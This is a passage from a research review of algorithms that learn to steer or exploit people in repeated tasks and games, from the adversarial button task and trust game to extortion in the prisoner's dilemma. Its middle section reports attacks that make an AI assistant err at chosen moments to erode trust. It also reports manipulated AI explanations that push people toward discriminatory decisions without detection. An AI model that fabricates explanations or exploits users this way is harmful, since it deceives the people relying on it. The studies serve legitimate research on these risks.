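For the button task, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 484 people from Dan and Loewenstein's published data. They then ran the adversary on 157 new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The average target share was 70% with these people, compared with 76.4% against the network itself. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to differences between the two groups of people.

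An even split between the two buttons is a fair baseline, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, found no significant preference for either button among the 484 people in the original data. If anything, those people chose the target slightly less often than the other button.

In simulated sessions, the adversary usually starts by rewarding the target button several times in a row. Once the learner has settled on that button, the adversary begins to "burn" the other button's rewards by placing them in rounds when she is unlikely to press it. If she presses the target with 90% probability in those rounds, she will find only 2 or 3 of the other button's 25 rewards, compared with 12 or 13 if the adversary had placed them while she was undecided.

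Meanwhile, the system rewards the target only occasionally, which barely weakens the participant's preference for it and saves rewards for later. When she chooses something else, the system briefly rewards the target more often to bring her back to it.

The adversary used a different strategy against some simulated learners that tended to alternate. When such a learner tried the other button, the adversary gave no reward, and the learner went straight back to the target in the next round. The adversary put a reward on the other button in that round, when the learner had just left it.

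A person steered in this way may be drawing a sensible conclusion from what she sees. Suppose she presses the target 70 times and is paid 20 times, and presses the other button 30 times and is paid 5 times. In her experience, the target pays 29% of the time and the other button 17%. Either button would have paid 25% of the time if pressed in all 100 rounds, but she can't know this without seeing the results of the presses she didn't make.

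### Why the wrong learner model costs so much

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested whether the method depends on knowing the learning rule by running it on 1,000 simulated Q-learners, which keep one running estimate per button. The system received only the learners' choices and rewards. Its adversary reached 73.4%, about what Dan and Loewenstein had achieved using the correct formula. The team then swapped the two adversaries.

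| Adversary trained against | Played against | Target share |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | 157 people | 70% |
| Model of people | The same model | 76.4% |
| Model of people | Q-learners (simulated) | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learners | Q-learners (simulated) | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 58.1% |

The 58.1% figure also comes from a simulation, so it is a prediction of how people would respond to the adversary trained on the textbook Q-learning model. It should be compared with 76.4%. It is 8.1 points above the 50% baseline, less than a third of the 26.4-point difference between 76.4% and that baseline.

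The reward schedules suggest why. The adversary for Q-learners gives only a few rewards for the target button in the first half. This is enough to keep a Q-learner choosing the target 70–80% of the time, because the other button has never given a reward and its estimated value stays at the minimum. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues observe that people often try the other button after several rounds without a reward, which the adversary for Q-learners may not account for.

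The trick for alternating learners fails in the opposite direction. When a Q-learner tries the other button and gets no reward, its estimate for that button drops a little and its estimate for the target stays the same, so it is barely more likely than usual to go back to the target. If it goes back 70% of the time, it will find 30% of the rewards the adversary hides, whereas a person who goes back 90% of the time will find 10%.

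Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one feature of a schedule at a time, but they are consistent with Eckstein and colleagues' finding that people track much richer information about the past than a single number per option.

### Extra mistakes, and trust followed by betrayal

The same method worked on two tasks with quite different aims. In a go/no-go task, people see 350 shapes one after another and must press the space bar for nine in ten of them and hold back for the rest. The adversary controlled the order of the shapes and tried to cause as many mistakes as possible without changing the number of each kind. Unlike the adversary for the buttons, it was open-loop, meaning that it did not adjust to people's responses.

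Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. Average errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7. The adversary put more of the "hold back" shapes towards the end, when people in the training data made more mistakes on them. It didn't group them all together, because people would then have stayed alert for a short stretch and done well.

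Two extra mistakes in 350 is a small but reliable effect. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, including anyone who reached that number because of the adversary. But the team recruited the second group after the first instead of assigning people to the two orders at random, so some of the gap could come from differences between the groups. The task also had no rewards, so the result provides little evidence about how people learn from them. The adversary probably exploited fatigue and the habit of pressing.

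The third task is much closer to exploitation in the ordinary sense. In each of ten rounds, a person (the investor) receives 20 units and decides how many to hand to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever she hands over, and the trustee chooses how much to return. If she invests everything and the trustee returns half, each ends the round with 30, compared with the 20 she keeps if she invests nothing.

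This time the network learned from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained two adversaries to play the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it received. One was trained to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. This strategy resembles that of the seller who gives an item away for 600 rounds and then charges full price, but the adversary learned it in training, whereas a theorist devised the seller's.

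The other adversary aimed for equal earnings. It was scored only at the end, losing a point for every unit of difference between the two totals. It repaid more, people raised their investments over the rounds, and the final gap was smaller than with either the greedy adversary or a random trustee. When people invested 10, it returned about 30%, which left each side with roughly 20. When they invest less than 5, no repayment can equalise the round, so in the early rounds it repaid generously to encourage larger investments.

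*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) takes a similar approach to groups. In the study, 640 people played in groups of four for 40 rounds. A mechanism divided a common pool of resources among the players, and each player decided how much to give back. The researchers used records of these games to build software clones of the players, so that a reinforcement-learning agent could test ways of dividing the pool on them and find one that kept it from running out. The same technique can be used to help people or to take their money.

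Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the greedy trustee took 273 units from people on average, and that people earned less than it did. At that average, an investor who handed over fewer than about 137 of her 200 units would have earned more by keeping them all. By contrast, a trustee that repays at random returns an average of 1.5 units for each unit invested.

The experiment didn't compare the greedy adversary with a simple rule that a person could write without a learner model, such as "repay well for three rounds, then stop". The adversary earned more than the random and fair trustees, but neither was designed to earn as much as possible. Without a test of such a rule, the experiment can't show how much of the 273 was due to the model. A competition on the button task did make this comparison.

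### A hand-made rule that did as well

Dan and Loewenstein set up their competition to compare choice architects, who work from qualitative principles such as the idea that first impressions last, with choice engineers, who use a quantitative model to predict each choice. Entrants could submit one fixed schedule and one adaptive program, each with a short rationale, and the organisers published data from 400 people to help engineers tune their models. To save money, they planned to assign more participants to the entries that were doing well and drop the others.

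The results appeared in 2025, in two articles printed next to each other in *Nature Communications*. In the organisers' article, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The best fixed schedule came from CATIE, which had done so badly in the organisers' simulations when they used it against Q-learner. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) explains that the name stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration, and that Ori Plonsky designed the model with Ido Erev. (Plonsky is also an author of the article. The rules allowed the organisers to invite winners to join it.)

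A CATIE learner sometimes repeats its last choice, sometimes follows a recent trend, and sometimes tries an option at random. At other times it compares the rewards each option gave after a similar run of results and picks the better option. The schedule computed from this model clearly beat those computed from Q-learning when tested on real people. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein propose comparing theories of choice this way, because a model whose schedules influence people's choices more has presumably captured more of what determines those choices. The transfer results above support this, since the textbook model produced the weaker schedule there too.

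The other article reports the entry that did best overall, an adaptive rule by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues that used no fitted model. The rule, called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), reached 69.8%. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of its designers recalls that when the team tried out fixed schedules on colleagues, people kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers began to suspect that people are attracted to a pattern they can follow, regardless of the reward it brings.

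RaCaS therefore puts the target button's rewards in a regular sequence, with gaps that grow as the person keeps pressing that button. If she presses the other button, the sequence temporarily becomes less predictable. The team tested the sequence on themselves and people around them, and adjusted when to lengthen or restart it. The competition then ran all the entries on 3,521 people, who each made 100 presses, and RaCaS beat every other program and schedule.

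One article credits quantitative models and the other credits qualitative insight. Both can be right, because CATIE won among fixed schedules, while RaCaS was adaptive. RaCaS could react to each press, an advantage unrelated to patterns, so comparing the two winners can't settle whether a learner model is worth having.

That advantage may explain most of its lead. The RaCaS team also entered a hand-made fixed schedule, which clustered the target's rewards early and hid the other button's rewards in rounds just after a reward on the target. It reached about 64%, not significantly below the winner of the fixed track. The team's adaptive schedule did about six points better than its fixed one. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a model-based strategist also gained six points by using an adaptive schedule instead of a fixed one.

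RaCaS is better compared with the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues. Both were adaptive and faced online workers in the same task, where RaCaS scored 69.8% and the adversary 70%. They never competed directly, and a competition winner's score tends to slightly overstate its performance, so there could be a small difference that these scores don't show. Still, a neural network fitted to 484 people had no visible advantage over a strategy designed by two doctoral students, so a strategy can do well in this task without a fitted model of the learner.

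The two methods also converged on similar behaviour. The trained adversary rewards the target steadily at first and then only occasionally, while RaCaS starts with short gaps between rewards and lengthens them. This similarity makes it harder to say why RaCaS works. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take its success as evidence that people value regularity, and that models based only on reward may be incomplete. But giving frequent rewards early and fewer later seems to work without any regular pattern. Separating these explanations would require comparing RaCaS with a version that gives equally frequent rewards at irregular moments. The designers list predictability, a sense of control and plain reinforcement as explanations that have yet to be distinguished.

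RaCaS also relied on assumptions about learners. Its designers had watched people play, and they based its hiding rule on a belief about what people do after a reward. With a fitted network, the builder doesn't need such insight. Dezfouli and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to produce one adversary for the buttons, one for the shapes and two for the trust game, whereas the idea behind RaCaS would be of little use to a trustee. Not needing that insight matters more to a company with hundreds of different screens than to a team with one task and several months to work on it.

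### Steering people through the advice they get

A system can also steer people by changing what they believe about a source of advice. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, took the role of an attacker who wants people to stop relying on a good AI assistant. Participants named the species of birds in photographs. They made a first guess, saw the answer of an AI that was right 96% of the time, and gave a final answer. The attacker could alter a photograph slightly so that the AI misidentified the bird.

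The researchers first asked 179 people to identify birds without help, and used how much they agreed on each picture as a sign of how confident people would be about it. A network trained on these answers classified new pictures as easy or hard for people with 87% accuracy. In the main experiment, 225 people did 16 tasks in which the attacker spoiled five of the AI's answers. The five were chosen at random for some people, and for others they were the answers for pictures on which the network predicted that people would be highly confident.

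Ten more tasks followed, without attacks, in which the AI was always right. People who had seen it fail on easy birds now followed it significantly less often than people who had seen it fail on random ones. The effect was small, with the timing of the errors explaining about 2% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI. Reported trust was also lower, though not quite significantly. Among people whose first guess differed from the AI's answer, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched. Because every group faced attacks, the experiment measures the added effect of good timing, not the total effect of the attacks.

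People in this experiment did learn, because what they took from earlier rounds made them miss out on good advice later. But the strategist modeled only their confidence, and it chose its five targets without reacting to anyone. Lu, Li and colleagues also built a closed-loop attacker that estimates a person's hidden level of trust from past decisions, looks two tasks ahead, and attacks only if the expected loss of trust outweighs a penalty for attacking. When the penalty was moderate, this attacker did better than attacking always, never, at random, or whenever the person was likely to be confident.

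This version was tested only on simulated people. The first test was easy because the simulated people followed a hidden-trust model fitted to the real participants, and the attacker fitted a model of the same form to them. This avoided the mismatch that made some schedules less effective in the button task. A second test, with a mixture of sceptical and trusting simulated people, was harder, but the attacker still came out ahead. Whether it would do so against real people is an open question.

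Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), changed the explanations given for an AI's predictions without changing the predictions. Their participants judged, for example, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant will reoffend. Each case came with the AI's prediction and a score for each feature, such as age or occupation, that was supposed to show how much the feature had contributed to the prediction. Li and Yin used the decisions of 272 people on four tasks to fit small neural networks that predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the scores. The networks predicted people's decisions correctly 65–79% of the time.

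They then used the networks to search for feature scores that would make a chosen decision as likely as possible. The total of the scores still had to favour the AI's prediction, so the explanation never openly contradicted the advice. The search didn't require access to the AI. In the adversarial version, the chosen decisions were discriminatory: that men had high incomes and women had low ones, or that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

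These invented explanations were shown to 310 new people, while 603 saw genuine ones from two standard methods. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap between groups in false positives and in false negatives, which gave eight comparisons across four tasks. Decisions were significantly more unfair under manipulation in three of the eight, and a fourth came close to significance. When the researchers used the same method to encourage correct decisions instead, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

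Such steering would harm the defendants and job holders being judged, not the participants. The effect would presumably be the same if participants learned nothing from one case to the next, because the network considers one case at a time and participants got no feedback after the practice cases. The study is still relevant because it shows that a model of human behaviour fitted to one group can move another group's decisions in the direction its builder chose, even with networks much less accurate than one might think necessary.

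### Repeat tests

The competition is the best evidence that the button result was not due to chance. Thousands of other people did the same task, and the strongest program steered them about as far as the trained adversary had steered the original participants. The go/no-go and trust results have no comparable support.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct replication, repeating the whole procedure with four language models in place of people. They fitted a network to each model's choices, trained an adversary against that network, and then had the adversary play the language model itself. In the button task, three of the models ended with a much higher target share than people did, and GPT-3.5 ended with a slightly lower one. All four models are now several generations old.

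| Learner | Target share before | Target share under the adversary | Greedy trustee's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | 70% | 273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 377 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | less than GPT-4 earned |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% | 205 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | less than DeepSeek-V3 earned |

GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 tended to settle on one button after an early reward, so the adversary could use up the other button's rewards with almost no risk that the model would collect them. GPT-3.5 kept trying the other button, as people do, and so chose the target button less often. The order reversed in the trust game, where GPT-3.5 went on investing after poor repayments and lost the most. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so cautiously that the greedy trustee had to keep repaying them. Because a habit that protects a learner against one adversary can expose it to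 another, ranking people or programs by how exploitable they are in general makes little sense.

This work shows that the procedure carries over to other learners. It had no new human participants, so it doesn't test whether the 2020 results would hold for people today. The average of 70% also covers large differences between individuals. In a 2026 reanalysis with small recurrent networks, George and colleagues class 36% of people as resistant.

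### Whether people notice

Nobody has published a proper check of what participants noticed in the button task, and Dezfouli and colleagues do not report asking them. RaCaS works only if people notice the pattern in the target's rewards, but they presumably miss that the pattern is there to keep them choosing the target. The remarks about having worked out the logic came from colleagues during informal trials, and the designers say future studies should collect participants' own reports.

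Li and Yin found that people shown manipulated explanations rated them about as transparent, useful, understandable and trustworthy as other people rated genuine ones. They conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. The ratings do show that it raised no general alarm. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation and so had nothing to compare it with. The ratings also didn't directly measure suspicion of tampering, since someone could find an explanation a little strange and still rate it highly.

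In the bird task, people noticed the errors, and the attack depended on their noticing. They had no way to tell that someone had caused the errors, and they blamed the AI.

Suspicion would help participants in the button task even if they couldn't work out the schedule. If they tossed a coin to choose each press, the adversary couldn't predict their choices and would have no good moment to hide a reward. But they have little reason to do this as long as their own results seem to confirm that one button is better.

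### What was at stake

The sums were very small. Dezfouli and colleagues paid 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each reward found in the button task. People had little reason to think hard about the few cents they missed under RaCaS. We can't tell from these experiments whether people with a week's wages at risk would resist better, or be steered just as easily and lose more.

The trust game had the highest stakes. Each unit was worth a cent, so an investor who kept everything was guaranteed $2, five times the fee for taking part, and one with a fair partner could make $3. It was also the only one of the three original tasks in which the program's gain came directly from what the person could have earned; in the go/no-go task, participants lost only accuracy.

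All the sessions were short, ranging from ten rounds of a trust game to a task with 350 shapes, and most participants were online workers who do many such tasks for pay. These workers may click quickly and with little attention, which could make them easier to steer or less responsive to rewards. They had also agreed to a job of fixed length, whereas a customer who goes twenty rounds without a reward can close the app. A system that needs to keep her has to use some of its rewards for that purpose.

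Dan and Loewenstein's budget rule required equal rewards on both buttons so that nobody could win by giving the target more rewards. A shop or an app has no such limit and can make its preferred option better for a while, as the greedy trustee did. Steering people under the equal budget is therefore harder than much of what a business might attempt. It is also less harmful, because a person who ends up on either of two equally good buttons has lost very little.

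## Experiments in which people play repeated games against computers

People have more to lose in the games below than in the button task, because the program often gains directly at their expense. They also have more ways to defend themselves. They see both players' moves after every round and usually know the payoffs, so they can play less predictably, retaliate, or try to train the program in turn.

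### Predicting the next move in rock-paper-scissors

A program can predict a player's moves in rock-paper-scissors from a table of counts. For example, it can record what she plays each time she has just played paper and then scissors. If she has followed this pair with rock six times out of eight, the program predicts rock the next time the pair comes up, and plays paper. A Markov model of order m bases its predictions on the last m moves, so this one has order two.

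A program that looks further back can detect more specific habits, but its table takes longer to fill. There are 9 possible sequences of two moves, 243 of five and 59,049 of ten, so a ten-move table will still be almost empty after 300 rounds.

The program in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) ran models of orders 1 to 5 side by side and used whichever would have scored best over the last five rounds, so it could adapt when a player changed habits. A second version used orders 1 to 10 and the last ten rounds. The program started each game with no data about the player. Fifty-two students played 300 rounds each for money, and the program beat more than 95% of them. In one lopsided game it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47.

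On average, the program finished about 36 rounds ahead. Against someone who chose at random, its lead would average zero and typically stay within about 14 rounds either way. A win earned two points and a draw one, so a player who finished 36 rounds behind scored about 12% less than she would have in an even game. She could have expected an even game against a program that didn't model her, or in equilibrium, so she did worse than she would have expected to in either case.

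The students only slightly favoured rock, playing it 107 times on average, compared with 96 for paper and 97 for scissors. Always playing paper would have put the program only about 10 rounds ahead, so most of its lead must have come from exploiting the order of the students' moves.

It is less clear that combining the models helped. In the 11 games against the ten-model version, the fourth-order model alone would have finished 48 rounds ahead on average, compared with 36 for the combination. This comparison is only approximate because the players were reacting to the combined program's moves. Also, nobody could have known beforehand which order would do best. Orders 2 to 6 generally did better than the others, which Wang, Huang and colleagues connect to the limits of human short-term memory, but the shortage of data for longer sequences would produce much the same result.

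The same idea works with more elaborate models. In a security game described in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* (Veksler, Buchler and colleagues, 2020), people played attackers who chose among four strategies, and a program adjusted the parameters of a cognitive model to each attacker during play. The program could predict most attackers' preferences 40–70% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. The strategist here is the defender, and most people would want it to succeed.

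### How close people come to random play

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability one third, regardless of earlier rounds, breaks even on average against any program. She can be less random than this and still avoid losing on average in the long run, as long as she is a no-regret learner (by the earlier theorem on constant-sum games).

People can come quite close to playing at random. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had 40 people play four blocks of 90 rounds. In two of the blocks, the computer chose its moves at random, with equal probability. As a group, the players won 33.4% of these rounds and showed no significant tendency to repeat a move after a win or change it after a loss.

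This result can be compatible with the prediction program's 95% success rate, because a group average can hide opposite habits. When Sundvall and Dyson tested each person separately, only 9 of the 40 players showed no significant bias in one random block, and only 11 in the other. Each person faced nine tests, so chance alone might have flagged up to a third of perfectly random players, but about three-quarters were flagged. A program that fits a separate table to each player can use habits that cancel out across the group. Players also had no reason to hide their habits in these blocks, because a computer that moves at random can't exploit them.

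*Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (Kikumoto and Mayr, 2019) found that how randomly people choose depends on whether they have just won or lost. The experiments used versions of matching pennies, a game with two options in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The simulated opponents switched options at fixed rates, from 20% of rounds to 80%. Against an opponent who switches often, a player should switch after a win and repeat their choice after a loss.

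After wins, people partly adjusted their own switching rate to the opponent's. After losses, they switched about half the time, almost regardless of the opponent. Giving them one second instead of 0.3 seconds before the next choice made no difference, and a similar pattern appeared when people played each other. Brain activity also carried information about the opponent's strategy after wins, but hardly any after losses. Kikumoto and Mayr conclude that a loss makes people set aside their idea of the opponent and choose more or less at random.

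This should partly limit exploitation, because when a program predicts someone correctly, she loses, and the loss makes her next choice harder to predict. But the students at the start of this section didn't break even, so the defence isn't complete. Kikumoto and Mayr also found that people still tended to repeat their last choice and to play win-stay/lose-shift, and a program could use both tendencies. Their simulated opponents never tried to predict anyone, so the experiments don't show how well becoming less predictable after a loss protects people against an opponent that does.

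### What an extortion strategy enforces

Randomising is of little use when both players could gain by working together. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other 0. Defecting always earns more within a round, but players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating.

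Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. That player needs to remember only the last round and follows a strategy of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of that round.

We can build such a strategy by starting with a player who always repeats its last move, then adjusting its chance of cooperating after each result. To find the adjustment for each result, we take X's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1, subtract three times Y's surplus, and divide by 26.

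| Last round (X, Y) | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus − 3 × Y's | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, X must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back. The adjustments therefore average out to zero. But each adjustment is just the number in the fourth column divided by 26, so that number must average zero as well. If s_X and s_Y are the average scores, this means

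s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1)

The argument holds however Y plays. The same construction with another multiplier χ gives s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P), where χ is called the extortion factor and P is the payoff for mutual defection. The divisor, 26 here, can be any number large enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives the strategy in the table as its example for χ = 3.

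Suppose Y always cooperates. X then stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and starts again with probability 7/26, so on average it cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. Y earns 3 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. X earns 3 in 7 rounds and 5 in the other 4, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Y's surplus is 0.91 and X's is 2.73.

If Y always defects, both end up with a score of 1, because X never cooperates after mutual defection. Y therefore does best by cooperating every time, even though X gains three times as much from it. A greedier X would give Y less reason to cooperate. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) gives general formulas in which a fully cooperative Y's score falls toward 1 as χ grows, while X's rises toward 4.33.

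X doesn't need a model of the learner, but extortion works only on someone who notices that X treats her better when she cooperates. A mean-based no-regret learner compares its actions while holding X's moves fixed. Defecting then looks better in every round, so it would learn to defect and both would earn about 1. Two extortioners who play each other also end up with 1 each.

### Why extortion failed in one experiment and paid in another

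X can also use the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 as its reference point. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) covers both cases with the relation κ(s_X − Z) = s_Y − Z, where Z is the reference point and κ equals 1/χ for an extortioner. With Z = 3 and κ = 1/3, X plays what researchers call a generous strategy, and its payoff falls three times as far short of 3 as Y's does.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs, which were strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, mildly generous or strongly generous. The students did not know that their opponent was a program. The strongly extortionate program enforced the relation worked out above, with a divisor of 13 instead of 26. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*,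 which reanalyzes the data, lists the payments as 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play against the same two strong programs. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether students knew they were playing a computer. With two programs, this made eight groups of 32.

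The table gives average scores per round for the strong programs, with the 2014 payments converted to the 5, 3, 1, 0 scale. The students' scores are approximate because they are calculated from total earnings in the 2014 experiment and from the enforced relation in the 2016 one.

| Experiment | Program | Program's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: 60 rounds, computer not disclosed | Extortion | 1.92 | 1.3 |
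| 2014: 60 rounds, computer not disclosed | Generosity | 2.37 | 2.8 |
| 2016: 500 rounds, computer disclosed | Extortion | 2.94 | 1.65 |
| 2016: 500 rounds, computer disclosed | Generosity | 2.26 | 2.75 |

In the 2014 experiment, the extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as is mathematically guaranteed, but less than the generous programs earned. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 68% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

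Hilbe and colleagues describe this refusal as costly punishment. When a student facing the strong extortioner cooperated 10% less, she lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. The ratio of 2.6 is close to the expected 3. The program enforces a rule that gives it three times her surplus, so when she cooperates less, it should also lose three times as much as she does.

The students may not have thought of it as punishment. More than half said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions, but they also tended to copy their opponent. They cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% after it had defected. Someone who only copies will settle into cooperation with a generous program, which opens by cooperating, but will get stuck in mutual defection with an extortioner, which opens by defecting and is never the first to cooperate.

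In the 2016 experiment, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more at both lengths, and their cooperation with the extortionate program fell over the 500 rounds. When they did know, their cooperation with it rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. By the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program was averaging 3.13, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

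The game has to be long because a student stuck in mutual defection must accept several losses before she can see that cooperating earns her more. When she first tries cooperating, she gets 0 in that round instead of 1, because the extortioner is certain to defect again. In the next round, the extortioner cooperates with a probability of only 54%.

Knowing that the opponent is a computer probably matters because people care less about fairness from a machine. Students who knew were more willing to cooperate after the program had defected. But the researchers described the opponent as a fixed computer program, so students may also have realised that punishing it wouldn't change its behaviour. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Either way, telling students that they faced a computer helped the extortioner.

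Students who knew about the computer and faced the extortioner for 500 rounds earned about 1.65 a round, well above the 1 they could have earned by always defecting, so accepting its terms was sensible. But those who faced the generous program for just as long earned about 2.75 a round.

People also try extortion on each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that these attempts succeeded only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in other games.

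### When people train the program

The roles can also be reversed, with a person strategizing against a program that learns. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), 681 people played 40 rounds against a program in a simulated market. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score list, and 50 played in a laboratory for money. Each side chose how much to produce. The price was 109 minus the total output (but never below 0), and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each side produces 36 units and earns 1,296 a round.

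The programs followed five standard learning rules, with some randomness added. People knew they were playing against a program with a fixed method, but not which one. The simplest program gave the best reply to the amount the person had just produced, which it calculated by subtracting that amount from 108 and halving the result.

A player can use this rule against the program. Suppose both are producing 36 and she raises her output to 54. The price falls, and she earns only 972 in that round, 324 less than before. The program's best reply to 54 is 27, so if she stays at 54 she earns 1,458 in each later round and recovers the loss after two of them. Economists call giving up some profit now to change what the other side will do later *strategic teaching*. The 1,458 is also her Stackelberg value in this game.

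One player found something better. This player repeated a cycle of four outputs with only slight variations:

| Player's output | Program's reply to her previous output | Player's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player flooded the market, which drove the program out for a round, and then collected high profits while the program gradually returned. This cycle earns an average of 1,520 a round, which is more than the Stackelberg value and slightly less than the 1,522 earned by the best possible cycle. The player commented "tried to trick him" on one game and "tricked him" on another.

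People earned more than the program under four of the five rules. The exception was a program that copied the output of whichever side had earned more in the previous round. Both sides sell at the same price, so as long as the price is above cost, the side that sells more earns more. If both are producing 36 and the player raises her output to 54, she earns 972 and the imitator earns 648, so the imitator moves up to 54 as well. The price then equals the cost and neither side earns anything. If she cuts back to 27, the imitator earns more than she does and stays at 54. She can get ahead for one round at most, because the imitator responds to higher output by raising its own, whereas the best-reply program cuts back.

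Imitation protects a learner only from falling behind its opponent. When people played against the imitating program, both sides' profits fell over the 40 rounds, and people earned less than half of what they earned against the best-reply program. Imitation also requires both sides to have the same choices, so a shopper can't protect herself by copying a shop's prices.

Human strategic teaching had limited success. People out-earned most of the programs, but first-time players still earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit, even against the programs that were easiest to exploit. Those who came back for more games earned more than the equilibrium profit against the best-reply program and against one that averaged over all past rounds. This could reflect their extra practice or the fact that they had chosen to return. The highest scores came almost entirely from games against a reinforcement-learning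 program that sometimes got stuck at a very low output, and Dürsch and colleagues put these scores down largely to luck.

People also treated programs more harshly than they treated each other. Their average output against programs was 33% above the equilibrium level, while people playing each other in a similar earlier experiment stayed 9% below it. This fits the explanation that students in the prisoner's dilemma cared less about fairness because they knew they were playing a computer.

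### Finding patterns in a program's play

In rock-paper-scissors, people exploit a program less fully. In Sundvall and Dyson's other two blocks, the computer followed a simple rule 70% of the time and otherwise moved at random. Someone who knew the rule could have won about 80% of rounds. People won 49%, about a third of the way from chance to that maximum.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models at this task. It used existing records of 411 people who had played 300-round games against 15 kinds of bot, and had four language models play the same bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against bots with fixed rules, largely because the models found the patterns sooner. By the end of the game, people won about as often as these three models. The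 smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its results declined as the game went on.

The researchers also ran an automated search for short computer programs that could predict each player's moves. The simplest program that predicted people well counts how often the opponent has played each move. The program for Gemini counts what the opponent plays after each of its previous moves, and the program for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger table. These programs are hypotheses about how the players think, chosen because they fit the data, but they would explain why the stronger models found complicated patterns more easily.

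A model that finds patterns in an opponent's moves could presumably exploit people too, without a learner model fitted in advance. The study didn't test this, and its bots followed much simpler rules than people do. The finding that assistant training makes language models worse at predicting people is also a reason to doubt it.

### When people recover and when they do not

Some of the bots in the 2026 comparison looked for patterns in the player's own moves and always played the counter to the move they predicted. A player who could work out the bot's prediction would know its next move for certain and could win every round. But both people and language models generally did worse against these bots than against the fixed rules. This may be because they did not consider that the bot was modelling them, since none of the programs that best described the players allowed for such an opponent.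 Beating a prediction program requires a player to recognise the patterns it has found in her own moves, whereas in the market game she only had to see how the program responded to her output.

People can still escape exploitation by changing the habits that the program has learned. Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, analysed 298 people who had played 300 rounds against a program that updated its predictions after every round. They used each person's moves to estimate which rule that person was following at each point, such as "after a win, play the move that beats your last one". People seemed to switch rules quite abruptly, every few rounds, and they regained an advantage right after each switch because what the program had just learned no longer applied.

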